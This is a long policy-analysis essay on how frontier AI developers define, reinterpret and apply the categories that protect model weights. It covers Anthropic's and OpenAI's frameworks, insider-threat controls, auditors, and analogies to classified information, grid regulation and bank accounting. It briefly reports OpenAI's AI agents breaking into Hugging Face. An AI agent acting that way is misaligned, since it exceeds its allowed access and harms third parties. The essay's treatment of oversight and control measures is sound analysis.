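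The text of version 2.2 supports Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy covers partners' premises in a separate requirement to document how models there will meet the same criteria. Habryka asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and reported that none shared Karnofsky's reading, though this is weak evidence because he chose whom to ask. He estimated that the broad reading put 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought that most of the people the exception covered were Anthropic's own staff.

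The dispute then turned to the word "access". The footnote refers to people with access to *systems that process model weights*. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he didn't know why the footnote was worded as it was. The difference matters for someone like a data-centre manager who can reach a server but isn't allowed to read anything on it. If she is an insider at all, the footnote's wording makes her a sophisticated insider, whom the standard doesn't cover, whereas Karnofsky's account would require Anthropic to be able to stop her.

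Habryka concluded that his original objection applied again, since many people at the cloud companies would then be in scope and might be able to take the weights. Karnofsky guessed that they would find this quite difficult, though he wasn't confident. Another commenter was more confident and pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can read customers' data. An outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that people with enough physical access to a machine have a long record of defeating its protections. The discussion did not settle whether the weights were safe from these companies.

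Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for large cloud providers, use a different word from "insider", or at least define the word. Any of these would have taken little effort. Without a definition, Anthropic could narrow its commitment just by reading "insider" more broadly, and no one would have a new version to compare with the old one. Heron's developer could likewise narrow its rules by deciding that a compressed file isn't a "saved copy".

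### The version 3.0 rewrite

Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. He also said the exchange had added to his doubts about putting so much detail in the policy, because it was hard to know in advance which measures would make sense. The next version, which GovAI says he led, removed much of the detail.

Anthropic had already moved in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced a list of specific ASL-3 safeguards with broader requirements so that it could adapt them as it learned more. It also dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation by outsiders, because it judged that those models weren't yet dangerous enough. Version 2.2 still included a fairly detailed security standard, which listed the attackers in scope and called for access controls, monitoring and independent testing. Anthropic also expected 5–10% of its employees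 to work on security or closely related areas.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer lists required controls for future capability levels. Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid" and preferred to state what a developer should be able to argue about its risks and which attackers that argument should address. The company promised to keep its existing protections or replace them with measures at least as robust. But the policy summarizes the existing security protections as "a number of noteworthy security controls", which gives readers much less to check than the old standard did.

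The definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders are also gone. Insiders now appear mainly in connection with AI that can dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that, once AI reaches that point, every frontier developer show that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its systems to do catastrophic harm. This is far more demanding than the May footnote, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendation alone. At that stage, it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, among other things.

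Anthropic argued in the introduction to version 3.0 that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold or only come close, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could provide some of the security that higher levels seemed to need. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the point of the policy. That would have been a purer case of redefinition than anything it did, because it would have kept the old labels while weakening what they required. Dropping the commitment openly is better because nobody can mistake the new policy for the old one.

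The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it harder to show its models had not crossed. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but added that it was getting harder to be confident about this and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold at the higher level. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Removing the lower threshold changed less than it might seem to, because Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for each new model clearly beyond Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 added sabotage as a risk category.

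Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy for GovAI, found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection but had weakened its commitments on future security. At the higher levels, the old policy called for protection against theft by states, which the new one only recommends. They were also concerned that Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but they noted that a footnote to the old promise had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

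Their first reaction to the rewrite was negative, but they warmed to it as they studied it. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. They also saw that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would bring heavy burdens. This problem matters for any system of tiers, since strict rules can encourage lenient classification. They still worried that the new arrangements depend mostly on Anthropic's reports about itself.

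One of those arrangements could reveal some changes in practice. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic has to keep to that description, or track and report any noteworthy departure from it, usually in a later report. For example, if the January report said that all of Heron's checkpoints need two approvers, and heron-31 stopped needing them in February, the developer would owe its readers an explanation within a few months. But if the report mentioned only "strong access controls", the developer could decide that nothing noteworthy had changed.

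### Two disputes about OpenAI

Two disputes about OpenAI concern safety duties rather than access to weights, but they involve similar questions about which models a category covers. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report describing a model's tests and risks. OpenAI said the model didn't need a separate system card because it was not a frontier model.

It may be reasonable to say that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since OpenAI already had models that were stronger in some respects. But "frontier" can mean the strongest model in existence, the company's strongest, or anything near the limit of current capabilities, and OpenAI was choosing the definition that determined whether it had to write a report. A definition based on training compute, like the one California later adopted, leaves developers less room to choose.

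The second dispute, in 2026, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI read the wording as requiring these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods.

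The critics thought one finding was enough to trigger the duty, while OpenAI thought it took two, so the company could have no extra duty for a model that everyone agreed was High. An access rule can have the same ambiguity. If Heron's policy gives strict protection to "unreleased models with dangerous capabilities", somebody will eventually ask whether it still covers a dangerous model that is already on sale.

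### Why internal changes are harder to see

These cases come from the part of developers' rules that outsiders can read. None involves an employee who relabelled weights, or dropped them from an inventory, in order to use them, so they aren't evidence of how often that happens.

When Anthropic changes its policy, it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences from the old one. Critics can then compare the two texts, as Greenblatt did within nine days. But if somebody changes heron-31's label, the only trace may be an entry in an internal log, among thousands of entries for routine corrections. The entry would show the change from "restricted weights" to "research file" and perhaps who made it, but probably not why. A colleague who found it might reasonably assume that the person was fixing a mistake.

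A developer that discovers a dishonest change might not announce it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it would periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches. Under version 3.0, it must promptly tell its board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. There can be good reasons for silence, such as an ongoing investigation or an unfixed weakness. Anthropic learned of the April 2026 incident, in which contractors used Mythos Preview without its biology filters, from an outside tip.

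An absence of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred. Suppose insiders at various developers had done this five times, and that developers noticed one case in five and disclosed one in ten of those they noticed. Each case would have a 2% chance of becoming public, and the chance that all five stayed private would be about 90%. These numbers are invented, and the true number of cases could be zero.

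Better internal records would help more than further argument about the odds. Anthropic plans to keep central records, and an AI search of them could find cases where someone lowered a label one day and opened a file the next. This would only work if the records include label changes and the person who made the change can't edit them.

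## Who may redefine what is protected

A log entry can show that someone changed heron-31's label, but not whether they had the authority to do so. Frontier developers publish a fair amount about who may rewrite their safety policies, less about who decides what the terms in those policies mean, and almost nothing about who labels a particular file.

### Writing, interpreting and applying a definition

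Whether heron-31 stays protected depends on three separate powers. The first is writing the definition of what is protected, such as "every saved copy of Heron's weights". The second is interpreting that definition when its wording is unclear, for example by deciding whether a copy compressed to 4 bits is still a "saved copy". The third is applying the definition to a particular file by labeling it.

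Companies tend to guard definitions most carefully because changing one looks like a serious decision. A new definition goes to a committee, but an interpretation can have just as much effect and may be only a two-line reply to an engineer's question. If the person in charge replies that compressed copies don't count, every compressed copy of Heron leaves the protected class, even though the policy's wording and version number haven't changed.

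An engineer who can only apply labels may mislabel a file, but a colleague can point to the definition and get the label corrected. If she also interprets the definition, she decides whether the colleague's objection is valid. If she can rewrite the definition too, she can change it so that the wrong label becomes correct.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying the policy out, propose changes to it together. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that also elects some of the company's directors. The Officer is also responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and for approving decisions to develop or deploy models. The policy doesn't assign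 those judgment calls to anyone else, though it doesn't prohibit the Officer from asking for advice.

Consultation does not require the trustees' consent, so the board could approve a new definition that they disliked. The trustees have more power over outside reviews. Since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the trustees' approval for its choice of reviewers, and they can demand an outside review of any Risk Report.

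The rule on mandatory outside reviews shows how much can depend on interpretation. Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that too much is missing. This is a good design because no single person can block the finding. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research.

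In November, Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, a day after judging that its newest model had not. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other where the company expects its research to go. Under the policy, the Officer still has to decide which model, if any, is now "highly capable".

The Officer is subject to some checks. Employees can anonymously report a suspected breach to at least one executive who doesn't work under the Officer. If the report is about the Officer's conduct, the possible recipients must include a board member. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the firm could confirm that the Officer had decided what a phrase meant without assessing whether the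 interpretation was sensible.

Colleagues are another check because they could notice that the description of a safeguard had changed, but fewer of them now see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share these reports with all staff who hold ordinary clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some of the material is sensitive enough to need tighter handling as the company grows, which is a fair reason.

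### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, makes the final decision when it's unclear whether the framework covers a model. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and recommends whether to adopt them.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, then makes the decision and can also act without the group. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decision when one is needed. A committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

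Anthropic's board has to approve a new definition before it applies, whereas OpenAI's board can overturn one afterwards. If OpenAI's directors take two months to act, a bad definition can be in force that long. However, a group is harder to persuade to accept a convenient interpretation than one official is, even if its members depend on the chief executive for reappointment.

OpenAI has used these powers recently. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages for a model, which are research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance. Moving a model from research to employee use is a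 reclassification, because employees can then use it for practical work. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear who decides when nobody consults the group.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the definition | Chief executive and Officer propose, board approves after consulting the trust | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, board can reverse |
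| Interpreting it | Officer | Advisory group, when it's unclear whether a model is covered |
| Applying it to a model | Officer approves development and deployment decisions | Leadership decides, informed by the advisory group |
| Applying it to one checkpoint | Not published | Not published |

The last row matters most for heron-31, and OpenAI comes closest to filling it. If a model might pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI promises to "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and bring it under the framework. But the company doesn't specify who selects the checkpoint or how it treats the others. It also requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure once a model reaches the High level, but doesn't say whether a file's label counts as infrastructure.

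A developer could publish which roles can edit labels without naming the employees who hold them. Keeping the names private is reasonable, since an attacker who knew them would know whose accounts to break into. But an attacker would learn very little from a statement that the security team sets the labels and researchers can't lower them.

### Executives who propose definitions

Anthropic recommends that developers guard against even their most privileged insiders once AI can dramatically speed up research. It expects this to require controls or monitoring that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing an internal usage policy. This non-binding recommendation applies at a threshold that Anthropic has determined it has now met.

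Circumventing a policy is different from changing it. Suppose Heron's usage policy forbids anyone to run an unfiltered model without a second approver. A chief executive who runs the unreleased heron-31 alone would be circumventing the policy, and good controls would stop him. But if he persuades the board to limit the policy to released models, he can run heron-31 alone without breaking any rule. A developer that takes Anthropic's recommendation seriously therefore has to control changes to the policy's definitions as well as access to the machines.

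Executives can still propose definitions, since they know what the company is building. Board approval can be a safeguard if the directors understand what they're approving. But a director who reads "the weights of Heron as customers use it" could easily take it for a tidier version of the old wording. She would be more likely to object if the proposal listed the 39 checkpoints that would lose their protection.

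The definitions are easier to reinterpret than to change, because a chief executive needs the board to adopt a new definition but only has to persuade the Officer, who is an employee, to read the old one generously. Anthropic already has a stricter approval rule for one easily abused argument. The chief executive and the Officer can approve an ordinary Risk Report themselves, but the board and the trust must explicitly approve one that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway. Anthropic could also require the board and the trust to approve any interpretation that takes models out of a protected class.

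The issue is likely to come up soon. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive frontier models, so somebody must decide which models those are. Anthropic was also considering updating its policy to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

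### How the United States classifies secrets

Governments have worked on this problem for much longer. Most U.S. government secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The order distinguishes original from derivative classification.

Original classification is the first decision that some information needs protection. Only the president, the vice-president, agency heads and officials with written authority may make it, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Derivative classification happens when somebody uses already classified information in a new document. An analyst who quotes a Secret report in a memo marks that passage Secret. She needs no special authority because she is only passing on somebody else's decision, but the document must identify her.

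She may not lower the marking. Under the 2009 text, only the official who made the original decision, a successor or supervisor with the same authority, or someone with written authority to declassify may do that. Far fewer people can therefore remove a label than can pass one on.

A company could adopt this rule almost unchanged. Any person or script that compressed or copied heron-31 would have to give the copy the same label. The researcher's script, which marks everything it saves as a "research file", would break the rule the first time it ran. Only the few people responsible for the restricted class could decide that a copy belonged in a different class.

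The 2009 text also forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. The ban concerns labels that are too strict, because an agency is usually tempted to hide things from the public. An AI developer could be tempted to restrict a bad test result to hide it from colleagues, but also to lower heron-31's label so that people can get the weights without requesting access. A company's version should therefore forbid anyone to raise or lower a label to hide a breach or to avoid a review or an access request.

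It's hard to prove why somebody chose a label, and critics have complained for decades that agencies over-classify despite the ban. The ban may be most useful for giving a junior employee something to cite when she refuses an instruction. The order backs up the ban with a procedure for challenges. People who hold classified information are expected to challenge its status if they believe it is wrong. Agencies may not retaliate against them, and they can appeal to an interagency panel. A developer could easily copy most of this procedure.

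The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts data about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, among other things, in a category called Restricted Data. The information belongs to this category from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it.

Some of it can later move to a less strict category, confusingly called Formerly Restricted Data, although it remains classified. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense must jointly determine that the information relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the ordinary rules for defence secrets would protect it adequately. Neither department can move it alone. (For information about other countries' nuclear programmes, the Energy Department decides with the Director of National Intelligence instead.)

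A developer could imitate this by requiring its research and security divisions to agree before a checkpoint moves to a class with weaker controls. The decision would then draw on the researchers' reasons for the move and the security staff's knowledge of what it would expose. But both divisions report to the same chief executive, who can tell them to agree.

The two departments also report to the same person, the president, but a president can't repeal the requirement for a joint decision because Congress wrote it. A president can replace an executive order by signing a new one, as Obama did with the order he inherited. A chief executive who can change the company's rules with one signature has the same kind of power over those rules. To get closer to the nuclear rule, a developer would have to put the requirement in something management can't change alone, such as a board resolution or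 a law.

Other parts of state secrecy don't transfer well to AI models. An agency can black out the secret paragraphs of a document and release the rest, but nobody can do the same with the dangerous part of heron-31. The pace is also very different, since US agencies are supposed to review their classification guides at least every five years, whereas Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026.

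### Legal duties when a framework changes

Some limits now come from outside the company. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and to record how and why they changed them. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, an unredacted copy of each update within five business days, so the office can compare passages that are withheld from the public.

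OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these two sets of rules. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of several departments and the executive leadership may propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is less than asking for their approval. It publishes these updates, with reasons, within 30 days.

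The 30-day period lets a change take effect before outsiders hear of it. If Heron's developer narrowed its definition on March 1 and published the change on March 31, 300 researchers could already have had access to heron-31 for a month. The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is material. Anthropic's promise to publish a new version by the day it takes effect is stricter on timing than California's law.

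A larger gap is that these duties apply to whichever document serves as the developer's legal framework. For OpenAI, that is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. That document contains the High and Critical thresholds, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may use different definitions. OpenAI could arguably change a definition in the *Preparedness Framework* without having to justify the change to California, as long as the *Frontier Governance Framework* stayed accurate.

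Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic was the first developer to write a weaker document for this purpose and that the document has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Internal use is where a downgraded checkpoint would matter.

Having two documents has some merit. If every sentence of a developer's most ambitious policy created a legal duty, its lawyers would remove the ambitious sentences. But anyone who relies on a promise about weights should check which document contains it.

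These duties also don't cover the other two powers. A developer has to publish a new definition in its legal framework, but the duties don't clearly require it to publish an email reinterpreting an old definition, or a changed label on one file. California's duty may not be permanent. According to thezvi, Calvin's list of complaints includes a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

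### What a whistleblower would have to know

An employee who notices an unannounced change can report it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it protects employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A storage administrator who notices that 300 people can suddenly open heron-31 may not qualify, even though she is among those most likely to notice.

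Both companies also have their own channels for raising concerns. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about how the company is carrying out the Preparedness Framework, and can request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. This helps an employee judge whether Heron is in the right tier, but it probably wouldn't reveal that one checkpoint had left the tier.

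Reporting a redefinition is harder still. Suppose the storage administrator looks up the policy and finds that it now covers only the version customers use. The 300 researchers are then allowed to open heron-31, and she has no breach to report. To report the change, she would need to know the old wording and suspect that somebody had changed it for a bad reason.

Regulators may be better placed than the public to learn about insider threats. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* states that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to report on risks from internal use. The guide proposes a common reporting format in which most information about insider threats goes to regulators in confidence. A report in this format can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, which avoids a great deal of repetition. However, the developer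 chooses that model, and is unlikely to consider a checkpoint it has classified as research data.

### Embedded evaluators and audits

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

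METR's team has six people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

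Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about the independence of evaluators chosen by the companies.

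METR's earlier work shows that an outsider with good data can dispute how a company applies its own definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that "we redacted a lot", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to speed up their own research, which would have made the danger worse. (This review was separate from the embedded team's work.)

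METR was judging whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set, and an auditor of weight security would be in much the same position. She asks for the list of protected files and checks that a sample of them have two-party control and complete logs. If the developer's definition covers only the version of Heron that customers use, the list contains one file. If that file passes, she can truthfully report that every protected file complied, but her report won't cover the other 39 checkpoints.

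The same thing happens on a smaller scale if somebody has relabelled only heron-31. The list then has 39 checkpoints, and all of them pass. Even a complete list might not be enough, because if she tested ten of the forty at random, she would have only a 25% chance of picking heron-31.

She would do better to build her own list. She could start from the previous year's definition, scan storage for files that look like weights, and ask the developer to explain any it had left out. That takes broad access to the company's systems, and METR's access may not be broad enough, because risk assessment staff don't necessarily see storage records or the log of label changes. The ban on architecture details probably wouldn't prevent a scan by file size, but it could make it harder to tell which model a disputed file came from.

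Private conversations with staff might reveal more than a scan. A researcher who no longer needs a colleague's approval for heron-31 can easily describe the change. According to Reuters, METR had proposed the day before Anthropic's announcement that developers allow private staff interviews and be open about limits on evaluators' access.

Legislation could take the decision about what is protected away from the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Under his proposal, as Mathur summarises it, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. A regulator with that power would need its own definition of a model, which the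 developer couldn't change.

This is still only a proposal. Illinois is due to require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, which leaves about a year to decide whether the auditor or the developer writes the list of files.

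## What happened when power companies and banks classified their own assets

An auditor working from a developer's own list of protected files is in much the same position as North American power grid regulators were in 2008. Each power company decided which of its equipment was critical, and strict cybersecurity rules applied only to that equipment. Banks have also had some freedom to classify their assets, and the classification affects how much money they must keep to cover losses. In both industries, regulators later took much of that freedom away.

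### How power companies listed their critical assets

In January 2008, the US energy regulator FERC approved eight mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid. An industry body called NERC, which FERC had certified to write and enforce such standards, had drafted them. Under the first standard, a company went through these steps:

1. It devised its own method of assessing risk.
2. It used that method to list its "critical assets", the power plants, substations, control centres and other equipment whose loss would affect the grid's reliability.
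3. It listed its "critical cyber assets", the computers and networks essential to running the equipment on the list of critical assets.

The other seven standards, such as those on staff training, physical security and recovery plans, applied only to critical cyber assets, so a company that listed none avoided most of the work.

NERC surveyed companies about the second half of 2008. Its chief security officer, Michael Assante, reported the results in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009), a letter to the industry. Only 31% of the separate companies that responded had listed at least one critical asset, and 23% had listed a critical cyber asset. Assante was more concerned that only 29% of companies that owned or operated power plants, and fewer than 63% of those that owned transmission equipment, had listed a critical asset.

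He gave two innocent explanations and didn't accuse anyone of cheating. Most of the smaller companies owned nothing important enough to need the strictest protection. Engineers also design the grid to survive the worst single failure, so an engineer who considers the loss of one substation may correctly conclude that little would happen and leave it off the list.

Assante objected that an attacker doesn't have to stop at one substation. Suppose the grid can cope with losing any one of a company's ten substations, but not three at once. If the company tests them one at a time, it lists none of them, even though an attacker who gets into a network they share could shut down all ten. Proposals to downgrade Heron one piece at a time would have the same flaw. An attacker could also operate the equipment maliciously, which may do more harm than switching it off.

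He suspected that some companies had started from an empty list and added whatever seemed critical. He suggested that they instead assume everything was critical and rule things out. NERC also planned to look more closely at two groups of companies in which 73% had reported no critical assets.

The survey can't show how many omissions were honest. But listing a doubtful substation would cost a company money straight away, while leaving it out had no consequences unless an auditor objected or somebody attacked it. Audits on this standard weren't due to start until July 2009. Even an honest engineer could easily have left most doubtful assets off the list. In a letter, FERC (2009) called the results "of significant concern" and said it had already told NERC to arrange for outsiders to review and approve the lists.

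### Fixed criteria for the grid

NERC first wrote guidance to help companies improve their methods. It then reviewed methods from companies of various sizes and concluded that they generally still didn't identify every critical asset. In February 2011 it proposed replacing the companies' methods with 17 fixed criteria. These would cover, for example, all transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or more and any power plant able to produce at least 1,500 megawatts.

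FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), a proposal to approve the criteria, compared NERC's survey figures for the companies' own methods with projections for the new rule:

| Equipment classed as critical | Companies' own methods | Fixed criteria (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Substations of 500 kilovolts or more | 270 | 437 |
| Substations of 300 kilovolts or more | 50% | 70% |
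| Control centres | 425 | 553 |

The new rule covered every substation of 500 kilovolts or more, so companies seem to have been leaving out about 38% of them. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different surveys, and the respondents may have differed.

Coverage didn't rise everywhere. The projections showed fewer generators with critical cyber assets, partly because the criteria excluded more small ones. About a quarter of control centres stayed outside the class. FERC worried that a published threshold would show attackers which equipment had no mandatory protection, and that a weakly protected system could give them a way into others connected to it.

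FERC also noticed that NERC's proposed penalties included a severe level for a company that had no list, but none for a company that left a critical asset off its list. FERC proposed that NERC correct this, since the later steps would never cover equipment missing from the list.

Some companies argued that the criteria covered too much. According to FERC's final decision, *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (Order 761, 2012), the Nevada utility NV Energy complained that the 500-kilovolt rule would catch lines that the wider grid didn't depend on. Hydro-Québec wanted companies to be able to keep using their own risk assessments alongside the criteria. The complaints were reasonable, because voltage is only a rough guide to importance. FERC approved the criteria anyway, as an interim step that protected more of the equipment that clearly needed it and treated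 companies consistently.

The order also stopped FERC and NERC from adding equipment to the mandatory class if it didn't meet the criteria, although a company could still protect that equipment voluntarily. An auditor who found that a small control centre could be used to attack a large one couldn't make the company list the small one.

Fixed criteria also give companies a reason to change the equipment itself. For power plants, the rule covered only computer systems that could affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation within 15 minutes. Suppose a plant has two 800-megawatt units that share a control system. If its owner gives each unit a separate system, each can affect only 800 megawatts, so the rule covers neither. This change may improve security, because an attacker would have to break into two systems. Splitting Heron's weights into small files to get below a size limit gives no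 such benefit if the same people can open all the files.

MISO, a grid operator in the American Midwest, feared that owners would take some generators out of service before the critical label applied to them. Planners had designated these generators as ones that must run to keep the grid stable. FERC disagreed with MISO. It was willing to consider letting owners recover compliance costs through their rates, and it had already conditionally accepted such an arrangement at PJM, another grid operator. Cost recovery would make the label less expensive for owners, which would also weaken their motive for disputing it.

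The 17 criteria never took effect, so the gains projected in the table never happened. In November 2013, FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (Order 791) allowed companies to go straight to a newer version, which sorted computer systems into high, medium and low impact. Every system that met the definition had to be rated at least low, which is close to Assante's suggestion to assume that everything is critical.

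This meant a company could no longer take a system out of the scheme by deciding it wasn't critical, but being in the scheme didn't guarantee much protection. The new standards had no specific security controls for the low category, and FERC ordered NERC to fix that. The definition of a covered system also kept a 15-minute test, so FERC told NERC to survey how much equipment the test left out. As recently as September 2025, FERC noted that most systems were rated low and had fewer requirements than the rest. Counting labeled systems would therefore show nearly complete coverage but not how well each system was protected.

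### Why a bank's classification matters

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put into the business or left in it. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so regulators require banks to hold more of it when their assets are riskier. The rules divide those assets into a trading book, for assets the bank plans to sell soon or use to profit from price changes, and a banking book, for most of the rest.

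The amount of capital required for the trading book depends mainly on how far prices might fall, and for the banking book on whether borrowers might fail to repay. Suppose a bank owns a bond worth €100 million, for which it needs €12 million of capital under the trading rules and €8 million under the banking rules. Moving the bond to the banking book frees €4 million, although it's the same bond and the same borrower. (These numbers are invented, and for some assets the banking book is the more expensive one.)

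The classification can also change how much capital a bank has. Banks must revalue everything in the trading book daily at fair value, roughly the price it would fetch in a sale, and count any fall as a loss, which reduces shareholders' money and therefore capital. Accounting standards have their own categories, which overlap with the regulators' two books, and banks moved many assets between the accounting categories in 2008.

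### The October 2008 amendment

The accounting standard IAS 39 applied to banks across the EU and in many other countries. Before the amendment, a bank that had classified an asset as held for trading had to keep valuing it at fair value. As prices collapsed in autumn 2008, banks had to report large losses on assets that some of them no longer planned to sell.

On October 13, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which sets the standard, let banks move some of these assets into categories where falling prices wouldn't immediately count as losses. The IASB's *Reclassification of Financial Assets* excluded derivatives and anything the bank had chosen to value at fair value from the start. A bank could move loans and similar assets if it had "the intention and ability" to hold them for the foreseeable future. It could move other trading assets, such as shares, only in "rare circumstances".

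In a press release that day, the IASB (2008) said the recent deterioration of the world's financial markets might be an example of rare circumstances. It also cited European leaders' concern that their banks were at a disadvantage to competitors, since American accounting rules already allowed such reclassification. A reasonable argument for allowing it was that when hardly anyone is buying, the latest price may be a poor guide to what a bank will receive if it waits for the borrower to repay.

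The amendment also allowed backdating, so banks could choose which assets to reclassify after seeing which prices had fallen. IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008) explains that a reclassification made before November 1 could take effect from as early as July 1. For example, if a bond was worth €95 million on July 1 and €80 million at the end of September, a bank could reclassify it in October as of July 1 and record it at €95 million. The €15 million fall would then no longer count as a trading loss.

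Fiechter (2011), in *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, studied the 2008 accounts of 219 European banks and found that about a third had made extensive use of the option to reclassify assets. The average amount reclassified was 3.9% of a bank's total assets, or 131% of shareholders' equity. For a bank at that average, avoiding a 10% write-down of those assets would have preserved about 13% of its equity. The banks that reclassified avoided substantial losses and reported significantly higher returns on assets and equity.

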